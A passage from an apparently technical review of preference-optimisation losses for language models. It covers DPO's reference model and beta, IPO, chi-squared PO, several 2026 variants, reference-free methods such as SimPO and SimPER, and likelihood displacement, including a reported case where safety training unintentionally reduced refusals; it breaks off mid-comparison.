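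β and the reference model are supposed to prevent this by penalising drift. They do less than the derivation of DPO suggests, and researchers have responded in opposite ways, some by strengthening the penalty and others by removing the reference model.

### What β and the reference model control

Writing out the margin separates the two models:

$$m = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} \;-\; \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

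The reference model never changes, so the second term is a fixed number for each pair. A developer can compute these numbers before training and then unload the reference model. Their values make every margin zero at the start, and β determines how far the policy must then move before a pair's effect on its updates fades.

The penalty on drift therefore acts only through responses in the dataset, as in the earlier example with four responses. The RLHF objective averages over everything the policy writes, but DPO uses that average only in the mathematical derivation of the best policy.

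Even for the stored responses, the loss constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities in each pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that datasets rarely constrain these ratios enough to determine a single best policy, so many policies can reach the lowest loss, including some far from the reference model.

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which Raheja and Pochhi describe, limits drift by measuring it directly. It keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty calculated on new samples from the current policy. These samples need no labels, because the KL divergence depends only on the probabilities that the current policy and the reference model assign. But HyPO has to generate text throughout training, which offline DPO avoids.

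### When one response always wins

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identified a failure that occurs even on the stored pairs. Suppose everyone prefers response A to response B. The Bradley-Terry model can predict a 100% preference only if the gap between A's reward and B's is infinite. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, which is then infinite however large β is, so the policy never produces B.

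People's preferences are seldom unanimous, but the labels for a single pair of responses often are. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that datasets commonly contain just one pair per prompt, so nothing keeps the fitted gap between the two responses' log-ratios finite. β then affects how quickly the policy moves away from the reference model, but not where it ends up. Predicting a 99% preference requires a gap of 46 at β = 0.1 and 9 at β = 0.5, and in both cases a larger gap would lower the loss further.

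In practice, the same network has to fit every pair, so similar pairs with opposite labels partly limit the gap. But a large model can memorise individual labels, as one did when Zhang and colleagues trained it with DPO on random labels.

Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this problem, even though its reward model is also fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers regularise the reward model, they argue, so it never reaches the extreme rewards that would fit the labels best. This underfitting keeps the final policy closer to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

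#### A squared loss with a finite target

To find a loss without this failure, Azar and colleagues wrote a more general objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ from a fixed comparison policy, and Ψ determines how much a given probability of winning is worth. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO corresponds to $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% is then worth almost six times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(q) = q$, so each percentage point is worth the same and the value never exceeds 1.

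The optimal gap between the two log-ratios is now 1/β times the difference between the responses' average chances of winning. A single label gives a noisy estimate of that difference. If $g$ is the gap for a pair, and the loss counts the pair once in each order, the winner's side has a target of 1/β and the loser's side a target of 0. The sum $(g - 1/\beta)^2 + (-g)^2$ is lowest halfway between them, which gives the IPO loss:

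$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\Big(g - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right],\qquad g = \frac{\hat r_w - \hat r_l}{\beta}$$

At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which makes the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one about 148 times higher than under the reference model. Below the target, training widens the gap, and above it, training narrows the gap again. Here are the gaps at which the two losses settle at β = 0.1 if annotators compare the same two responses many times:

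| Share preferring A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 |

IPO also reduces the effect of a small majority. In the earlier example of a blunt medical answer that 60% of people preferred, DPO's optimal policy chose that answer over the gentler one 98% of the time at β = 0.1. IPO's optimal policy would choose it 73% of the time.

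The same β constrains the model differently in IPO and DPO. IPO's target corresponds to a DPO margin of 0.5 at every β, and at that margin DPO still pushes the margin higher with about three quarters of its initial strength. Comparing the two at equal β would therefore mostly show that IPO moves the model less from its starting point.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the squared loss keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities near the reference model's ratio. But the loss constrains each individual probability no more than DPO does. It also gives every pair the same target, whether the chosen response was slightly or far better.

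Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems with a handful of possible responses. It has done less well on language models. In *SimPER*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tuned several losses on four 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and IPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.3 to 6.5 points below DPO's on all four. Unlimited gaps are a mathematical flaw in DPO, but they may not be what limits its scores in a short training run.

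### Changing how the loss measures drift

IPO changes the value of winning and keeps the KL penalty. Another approach keeps the Bradley-Terry model and replaces the KL divergence. An *f-divergence* measures the distance between two distributions by applying a convex function $f$ to the ratio of their probabilities and averaging the result. A 2023 method called f-DPO extends DPO's derivation to many such functions. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give the general relation between the reward and the optimal policy:

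$$r(x,y) = \beta\, f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right) + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did in DPO. For the KL divergence, $f(z) = z\log z$, whose derivative is $\log z + 1$. The 1 also cancels, which leaves DPO. Other choices of $f$ give different implicit rewards, and Raheja and Pochhi report that the choice affects whether the policy concentrates on a few high-reward responses or keeps a broader range.

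The relation holds only if $f'$ is undefined at zero. This condition ensures that the optimal policy gives nonzero probability to every response the reference model could write.

#### The chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL divergence penalises very large increases in probability too weakly. Suppose the reference model writes a response once in a million times and the policy writes it once in ten, a ratio of 100,000. The KL divergence multiplies the logarithm of this ratio, about 11.5, by the policy's probability of 0.1, so the response adds about 1.2. The chi-squared divergence multiplies the ratio itself by 0.1, so the same response adds about 10,000 (up to a constant factor).

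The size of the ratio matters because it indicates how little evidence there is about a response's reward. A response that the reference model almost never writes will rarely appear in data sampled from that model, so its learned reward is mostly a guess. Huang and colleagues proved that the chi-squared divergence limits how much a reward model's error can grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

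Their method, χPO, adds the two divergences together. A chi-squared penalty alone could give some responses zero probability, and the derivation would fail. Adding the KL divergence prevents this. The combined function has the derivative $z + \log z$, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(\rho_w) - \beta\,\phi(\rho_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z,\qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

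The full version also clips the difference inside σ so that it can't exceed twice the largest possible reward.

DPO treats log-ratios of +2 and −2 for the chosen and rejected responses the same as log-ratios of −1 and −5, because both pairs differ by 4. In χPO, the gap between the two values of φ is 11.3 in the first case and 4.4 in the second. Raising the chosen response's probability therefore lowers the χPO loss much faster than reducing the rejected response's probability, and the gradient shrinks before the chosen response's probability has grown very far. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the optimal χPO policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about $1 + R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ for DPO. With $R = 1$ and β = 0.1, these limits are roughly 11 and 22,000. The limit on how far a response's probability can fall is about the same for both methods.

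#### Is over-optimisation a lack of data or a flaw in the method?

Huang and colleagues ask whether offline data contains too little information to prevent over-optimisation, or whether existing methods use it badly. They answer with an example that has one prompt and a dataset of $n$ pairs. The reference model gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time, and each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$. One rare response is worth 1, while the other rare response and everything else the model writes are worth 0. There is a reasonable chance that neither rare response appears in the dataset. Training then has no evidence about which of the two is better and may favour the wrong one.

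Suppose the guess is wrong, with $n$ = 1,000 and β = 0.05. According to the formulas, DPO's optimal policy writes the worthless rare response 96% of the time, although the dataset contains no evidence about it. Its average reward is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference model. The χPO policy writes that response only 0.5% of the time and the safe response 99% of the time, for an average reward of almost 0.5. Both policies follow from the same mistaken reward, so the difference comes entirely from the penalty.

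A larger β would fix the problem in this case. At β = 0.15, DPO would give the safe response 94% of the time. But Huang and colleagues also construct a harder example in which DPO fails at every β, because it relies too much on the guess when β is small and learns too little from the data when β is large.

Their general guarantee depends on *coverage*, which measures how well the reference model's samples represent a given policy $\pi$:

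$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

$C^{\pi}$ equals 1 for the reference model, 2 for a policy that always gives a response the reference model writes half the time, and 50 for one that always gives a response it writes 2% of the time. With a suitable β and n preference pairs, χPO's average reward falls short of any chosen policy's by an amount at most proportional to $\sqrt{C^{\pi}/n}$. Matching the policy with a value of 50 as closely as the one with a value of 2 would therefore take up to 25 times as many pairs. For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even when good policies are well covered.

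The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy, that rewards have a known limit, and that both responses in every pair came from the reference model. UltraFeedback and source-labelled pairs violate the last assumption. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward, so it is more useful for choosing a penalty than for estimating how many pairs a developer needs.

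### Adapting β and the reference model

In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the best value of β depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, which nobody knows in advance. Setting β proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset, still gives a somewhat weaker guarantee for every policy at once. Under this rule, a dataset four times as large would halve β, because better evidence justifies moving further from the reference model.

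Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), a 2024 method, updates the reference model during training, either by gradually blending in the policy's weights or by periodically replacing the reference model with a copy of the policy. Each full replacement resets every margin to zero, so pairs that had almost stopped affecting the policy return to a gradient weight of 0.5β, half the maximum. This limits how far the policy moves between replacements but allows more drift in total. If IPO used the same schedule, its target gap of 5 would become 10 after one replacement and 15 after two. Barla and colleagues class both trust regions and IPO's bounded target as heuristics that can work well but offer no guarantee against over-optimisation.

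### Three proposals from 2026

#### Comparing hidden states

Probabilities of exact wordings are a crude measure of how much a model has changed. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share no words but mean almost the same thing, while "Hi there" and "Hit there" differ by one letter. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, use this example to argue for measuring drift in the model's hidden representations. Their method, GANPO, adds a second penalty to an existing preference loss:

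$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, D\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the distributions of the policy's and the reference model's final-layer hidden states. These distributions have no formula, so the researchers estimate the divergence with a *discriminator*, a small network that learns to identify which model produced a given set of hidden states, while the policy learns to make its states harder to distinguish from the reference model's. Generative adversarial networks, originally developed to produce realistic images, are trained in the same way.

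At each step, the policy and the reference model both process the chosen and the rejected response, which gives four sets of hidden states. One discriminator specialises in chosen responses and another in rejected ones. The first learns to score the reference model's states for the chosen response above the policy's states for the same response, and to score those above the reference model's states for the rejected response. It therefore learns something about response quality as well as about which model produced the states.

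GANPO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 27.8 to 29.7 for Gemma-2-2B and from 32.3 to 33.9 for Llama-3-8B, without making answers longer. Scores on mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness changed by less than half a point. The win-rate gains are small enough to need confirmation with other judges.

GANPO's benefit was clearer at higher sampling temperatures, which make the output more random. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit formatting instructions, the DPO model's accuracy fell by nearly 20% as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, while GANPO's fell less. The discriminator's scores also remained fairly reliable on very random text. At a temperature of 2, they had a correlation of 0.52 with a strong reward model's scores, while the scores of a reward model trained on UltraFeedback had a correlation of −0.50.

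Keeping hidden states close doesn't seem to be enough on its own. When the researchers replaced the discriminator with a fixed penalty on squared distance, the Gemma model scored 27.0, slightly below plain DPO. GANPO also compares the policy and reference model only on text in the dataset, so, like DPO, it doesn't check how they differ on other responses. And if the reference model's representations are poor, the penalty keeps the policy close to them.

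#### Trusting only what several models agree on

χPO's guarantee needs responses from the reference model. Barla and colleagues wanted one that would also apply to data such as UltraFeedback, where the responses come from other models whose probabilities are unavailable. Their method, PEPO, splits the dataset into $L$ parts and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To save memory, each policy consists of the same base model plus a small set of added weights. When answering a prompt, PEPO gives each response a probability based on the least enthusiastic policy:

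$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell\le L}\;\tilde\pi^{\ell}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta^{\ell}(x)}$$

The term $\zeta^\ell(x)$ puts the policies on a common scale. Suppose that, on this scale, three policies give a response probabilities of 40%, 35% and 1%. PEPO uses the lowest, 1%, because a real improvement should show up in every part of the data, and a chance pattern in one part usually won't appear in the others.

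Sampling exactly from this distribution is slow because PEPO draws a response from one policy, accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the other policies agree, and tries again after each rejection. The researchers used a faster token-by-token approximation for most of their tests.

With enough policies, PEPO's win rate rose and then stayed level during the epochs when DPO's fell. At each method's best epoch, PEPO's answers beat the starting model's 76.1% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 87.2% for Mistral-7B. χPO reached 70.7% and 82.8%, and DPO with an added supervised term reached 69.7% and 72.4%. Both χPO and DPO with the supervised term were run outside the conditions their theory requires, so the comparison is a fair test of their practical use but not of their theory.

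PEPO's theory also doesn't match its practice. The proof covers the *tabular* case, which treats each response as unrelated to every other, and the data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. It also requires many policies. Even with one prompt, ten possible responses and a 5% allowance for failure, the formula gives 27, while two or three worked best in the experiments. Using more made some models worse, since each policy had less data to learn from. The proof therefore doesn't explain the results on language models, though the principle of relying on agreement may.

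Another drawback is that PEPO doesn't produce a single trained model. Developers have to run several policies for every answer, and they can't start another stage of training from the result.

#### Moving away from the reference model's favourite answer

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, takes almost the opposite approach. The method, DPOP (an abbreviation it shares with the older DPO-Positive), keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty on $y_g$, the response that the reference model generates by always picking the most probable next token. The developer generates this response once per prompt before training. The idea is that, without the penalty, the policy may keep giving the reference model's default answer.

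The penalty applies only when the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, and it grows with the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\cdot\frac{2}{\beta_p}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta_p}{|y_g|}\log\pi_\theta(y_g\mid x) - \gamma_p\right)$$

Training treats the factor before the dot as a constant, so the penalty lowers the probability of $y_g$ and doesn't directly change the pair. The settings $\beta_p$ and $\gamma_p$ control how the penalty changes with that probability.

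DPOP's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 46.4% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 41.8% for DPO, and 78.2% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 66.9%. These are large gains, but Sun searched over penalty settings and reported those with the best AlpacaEval scores, which favours DPOP. Sun did not test mathematics, factual accuracy or safety, where the reference model's default answer is often correct and worth keeping. Longer responses usually have lower total probability, so the penalty will often apply simply because the chosen response is longer.

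If the gains also appear on other tests, they suggest that staying close to the reference model helps only where that model's behaviour is worth preserving.

### Can training do without a reference model?

SimPO, the 2024 method that averages log-probabilities over a response's length instead of comparing them with a reference model's, also requires the chosen response to win by a target margin γ:

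$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)\Big],\qquad a_i = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{|y_i|}$$

Here $a_i$ is a response's average log-probability per token. In DPO, the reference model gives each pair its own fixed number. SimPO replaces these numbers with a single one, γ.

Averaging over tokens stops length from dominating the comparison. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a total log-probability of −80, and the rejected one has 200 tokens and a total of −150. The chosen response is far more likely in total but slightly less likely per token, at −0.80 against −0.75. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the value inside σ is −1.1, so the pair's gradient weight is about 75% of its maximum.

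SimPER goes further and has no β or γ. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = -\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\right) + \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)$$

Each exponential is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. This is the inverse of its *perplexity*, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The loss for a pair therefore lies between −1 and 1. The push on each response's average log-probability equals its current mean token probability, so a rejected response gets a push of 0.5 when its mean is 0.5, but only 0.05 when its mean has fallen to 0.05. SimPER thus suppresses a rejected response less as it becomes less likely, without needing a reference model.

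#### What still limits drift

A policy trained without a reference model still begins as the SFT model, and its training settings limit how far it can move from there. Common optimisers change each weight by roughly the learning rate, or less, at every step. With 62,000 pairs, 128 pairs per step and a learning rate of 0.0000005, each weight can change by no more than about 0.00024 in one epoch. Doubling either the number of epochs or the learning rate doubles this limit. These settings restrain the model's behaviour on all prompts, including those outside the dataset, but they restrict useful changes as well as harmful ones.

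SimPO's margin, γ, also affects drift. A pair's weight in the gradient falls below half its maximum only after the chosen response leads by more than γ, so a larger γ makes training separate the responses further. Xiao and colleagues found that SimPO's results were very sensitive to γ and that the best value differed between models. Developers therefore still have to decide how far the policy should move, even without a reference model. SimPER has no such setting in its loss, but developers still have to choose the learning rate and the length of training. ORPO and CPO replace the reference model with a supervised loss on the chosen response.

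#### The evidence for and against a reference

Xiao and colleagues' comparison favours dropping it. The two base models trained on UltraFeedback, and the two instruction-tuned models trained on pairs of their own samples. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B instruct | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
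| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPER | 22.4 | 37.8 | 25.2 | 48.5 |

Training without a reference model doesn't have to damage mathematics, although it may make a model lose more of its other abilities. On GSM8K, the Llama base model scored 38.7 after DPO, which uses a reference model, and 31.5 after SimPO, which doesn't. SimPER also uses no reference model, but it scored 51.0.

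SimPO and SimPER also differ from DPO in averaging over length, so the table can't show how much of their lead comes from removing the reference model. Xiao and colleagues tested the two changes separately on SimPER. Adding a reference model lowered the Llama base model's GSM8K score from 51.0 to 45.2 and its TruthfulQA score from 62.6 to 50.8, though a few other scores rose slightly. Removing the length averaging instead lowered the same two scores to 44.3 and 46.9. This is good evidence that SimPER works better without a reference model, but its loss differs so much from DPO's that the result may not hold for DPO.

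Other results suggest that a reference model can still help. Adding GANPO's penalty, which compares the policy with a reference model, raised SimPO's win rate from 48.3 to 50.5 for Llama-3-8B and from 36.0 to 36.7 for Gemma-2-2B. AlphaDPO modifies SimPO's loss by adjusting the target margin for each pair according to how far the policy has moved from the reference model on that pair. In Sun's experiments, AlphaDPO scored higher than SimPO on Gemma-2-9B (74.9 against 73.1) but lower on Llama-3-8B (41.5 against 44.0).

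In theory, using a reference model stronger than the policy's starting point could also help. DPO's optimal policy reweights the reference model's probabilities, so a better reference model gives a better optimum from the same pairs. The stronger model would also provide a second check on each label. Suppose the starting policy gives the chosen response $e$ times the probability of the rejected one, and the stronger model gives it $e^6$ times. The policy's log-ratio then starts 5 below the reference model's, and at β = 0.1 the pair's gradient has a weight of 0.62β instead of the usual 0.5β. If the stronger model instead makes the rejected response $e^6$ times as probable as the chosen one, the weight is 0.33β, so a doubtful label has less influence.

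The benefit of a stronger reference model depends on it writing similarly to the model being trained. If the stronger model would rarely write either response, its probabilities for them are a poor guide to quality, and Raheja and Pochhi warn that DPO's implicit reward is badly calibrated in such cases. Jiang and colleagues rejected a stronger model as GANPO's anchor for a related reason, arguing that the discriminator would learn superficial differences in style. The argument for a strong reference model is plausible but has much less experimental support here than the argument for dropping the reference model in chat training.

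The case for keeping a reference model is strongest when the dataset covers few of the responses the policy might write, because χPO's protection against over-optimisation depends on using that model to identify rare responses. In DPO, IPO and χPO, a developer can record the reference model's probabilities before training and so need not hold it in memory during training, which weakens the memory-saving argument for dropping it.

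## Why can training make the preferred response less likely?

A model trained with DPO often becomes less likely to write the chosen responses than it was before training. The loss allows this because it depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected log-ratios. For example, log-ratios of −2 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −2, but in the first case the policy is only about a seventh as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response.

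During training, the average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall even as the preference loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The decline often follows a brief rise, a pattern that *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports for language models and *ACPO* (2026) reports for models that also read images. Once the decline starts, it tends to continue. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs, and 99.6% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch became less likely again in each of the next three.

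### How lowering one response lowers another

DPO can make the chosen response less likely, even though its gradient pushes that response up, because a language model's responses share parameters. An update that suppresses one response therefore also affects others. If the model instead stored a separate score for every response, a training step on a single pair would always make the chosen response more likely.

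Razin and colleagues worked this out for responses of a single token. The model turns the prompt into a hidden representation $h$, and each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, called its *unembedding*. The inner product of the two is the token's score, which determines its probability. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, which changes the log-probability of each token in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l\rangle \;-\; \sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x)\,\langle W_v,\; W_w - W_l\rangle$$

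A token therefore becomes more likely if it lines up with this direction better than the probability-weighted average over all tokens. The chosen token may line up worse than that average, in which case it becomes less likely.

Suppose each unembedding has two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis. "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.5, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction (0.5, −1), towards less emphasis but also towards slightly more agreement:

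| Token | Current probability | Inner product | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 0.5 | +0.93 |
| No | 70% | −0.5 | −0.08 |
| Never | 10% | −1.75 | −1.33 |

"No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but its own probability falls slightly, and "Yes" gains the most. Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which always makes the chosen token more likely, so displacement occurs only if the effect through $h$ lowers that token's probability by more.

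The same thing happened in real models. Razin and colleagues trained each model on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preference | Chosen token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | – |
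| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the lost probability went mainly to harmless variants such as "yes" in lower case. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite answer. Researchers had previously attributed displacement to conflicts between training examples or between the tokens of a long response, but this experiment had only one example and one token. Displacement also occurred in base models without supervised fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO.

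### Squeezing towards the most likely output

Longer responses also contain tokens that the loss only pushes down, because once two responses diverge, the rejected one's tokens appear in contexts that the chosen one never reaches. Lowering one token's score raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them rises most.

Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4.9% and 0.1%, and the last is the rejected one. If the scores can move freely, a gradient step of size 1 against the rejected token changes the probabilities to 88.7%, 8.7%, 2.6% and 0.02%. The rejected token had only 0.1 percentage points to lose, so almost all of the leading token's gain of nearly nine points came from the two plausible alternatives. Ren and Sutherland called this the *squeezing effect* in 2025.

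In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured this effect in Pythia-410M, a small model they trained on HH-RLHF. DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9, rejected responses by 26.4 and unrelated responses by 27.6, while raising that of the model's most likely output by 5.9. DPO also had one of the largest margins in their comparison, so a large margin can occur even when other responses become much less likely.

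### Which pairs cause displacement?

Razin and colleagues extended their analysis to longer responses and derived a measure of how much a pair is likely to cause displacement. Let $a$ be the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $b$ the same sum for the rejected one. The *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle a, b\rangle - \lVert a\rVert^2$$

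A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. For $a$ = (3, 1), the score is 2 if the rejected response has $b$ = (4, 0) and −6 if it has $b$ = (0, 4). The derivation treats hidden representations as freely adjustable and drops some coefficients, so the score needed an experimental test.

The researchers scored every pair in UltraFeedback and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. Ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Chosen responses became more likely after training on the lowest-scoring pairs and much less likely after training on the highest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement, and neither did the similarity of the two responses' final hidden representations.

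CHES depends partly on the length of the responses. Hidden representations of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version when they filtered data.

### Training to refuse, and refusing less

The most worrying result in *Unintentional Unalignment* comes from safety training meant to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more harmful requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. If a judge model found that only one response was a refusal, that response became the chosen one. Otherwise, a reward model decided between them.

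After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The trade-off between refusals and helpfulness that often occurs in safety training can't explain the fall, because this dataset had no examples meant to keep the models helpful.

Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. These pairs resemble the example in which "No" is preferred over "Never". Suppressing one refusal made refusals in general less likely, and some of the probability they lost moved to compliant responses. Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs with two compliant responses.

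On-policy data usually helps DPO, but here it contributed to the problem because a model that nearly always refuses supplies few pairs that contrast refusal with compliance. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusals.

When the researchers filtered the data to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Adding a supervised term on the chosen response also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less than filtering did.

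Discarding at least 85% of a dataset leaves much less data for training. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs can still carry useful information and trains on them separately. Its method searches for small weight changes that raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected one's, instead of following the gradient of the margin.

The case for removing similar pairs is compatible with the evidence for CLAIR's small revisions and for Huang and Goyal's DCRM, which favours pairs with few differences. DCRM also requires a gap in quality, and a CLAIR revision corrects something in the original, whereas a model can learn little from two adequate refusals except their wording. Razin and colleagues' result on edits also suggests that similar wording does not cause displacement.

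### When is a falling probability harmless?

A chosen response is usually one of many good answers to a prompt. If training shifts its probability to equally good paraphrases, users lose nothing. Razin and colleagues call this *benign* displacement and suspect it is common in general chat training, because DPO so often improves chat models. Displacement is *catastrophic* when the probability shifts to much worse responses. This is more likely when few alternatives are acceptable, as with refusals or correct solutions to a mathematics problem.

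A fall in the preferred response's probability can even be desirable. Suppose a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, and the dataset prefers answers worth 8 to answers worth 6. Making the answers worth 8 more likely would make the model worse. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* gives this example and estimates that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of UltraFeedback's chosen responses.

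Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether models perform better when they give the chosen response a higher probability. They trained two Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at many settings. A reward model compared the answers with those of other models. Higher probabilities did not consistently improve results, and very high ones often made them worse. Models that gave chosen responses a high probability recalled facts better, while a slightly lower probability made answers more varied and improved results on new prompts.

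Shi and colleagues suggest watching the ten most likely next tokens for signs that the decline has gone too far. At first, probability spreads more evenly among these tokens, which is harmless. If it then begins to concentrate again, other tokens are displacing those of the chosen responses. If the ten tokens' combined probability falls, the output is becoming more random, and the model may start switching between languages.

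### Losses that control each probability

Developers often counter displacement by adding a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term for the chosen response. Other methods change the preference loss itself.

#### DPO-Positive and a bounded alternative

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. It adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Positive}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \lambda\max(0,\,-\hat r_w)\big)\Big]$$

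With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one still give a loss of 0.51, but −2 and −6 now give 1.04. When the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model, the push on it is also six times the push on the rejected response. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that Pal and colleagues used values of λ from 5 to 500.

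The penalty is inside σ, so lowering the rejected response's probability further can offset it. With the chosen log-ratio still at −2, lowering the rejected log-ratio to −16 brings the loss back to 0.51. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection in *Rethinking DPO* and propose Bounded DPO (BDPO), which replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with an average of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. That average cannot fall below half the reference model's probability, so suppressing the rejected response can widen the log-ratio gap by at most ln 2, about 0.69. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from making the chosen response more likely.

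They compared the methods on Qwen2.5 models, using IFEval for instruction-following and GSM8K for mathematics:

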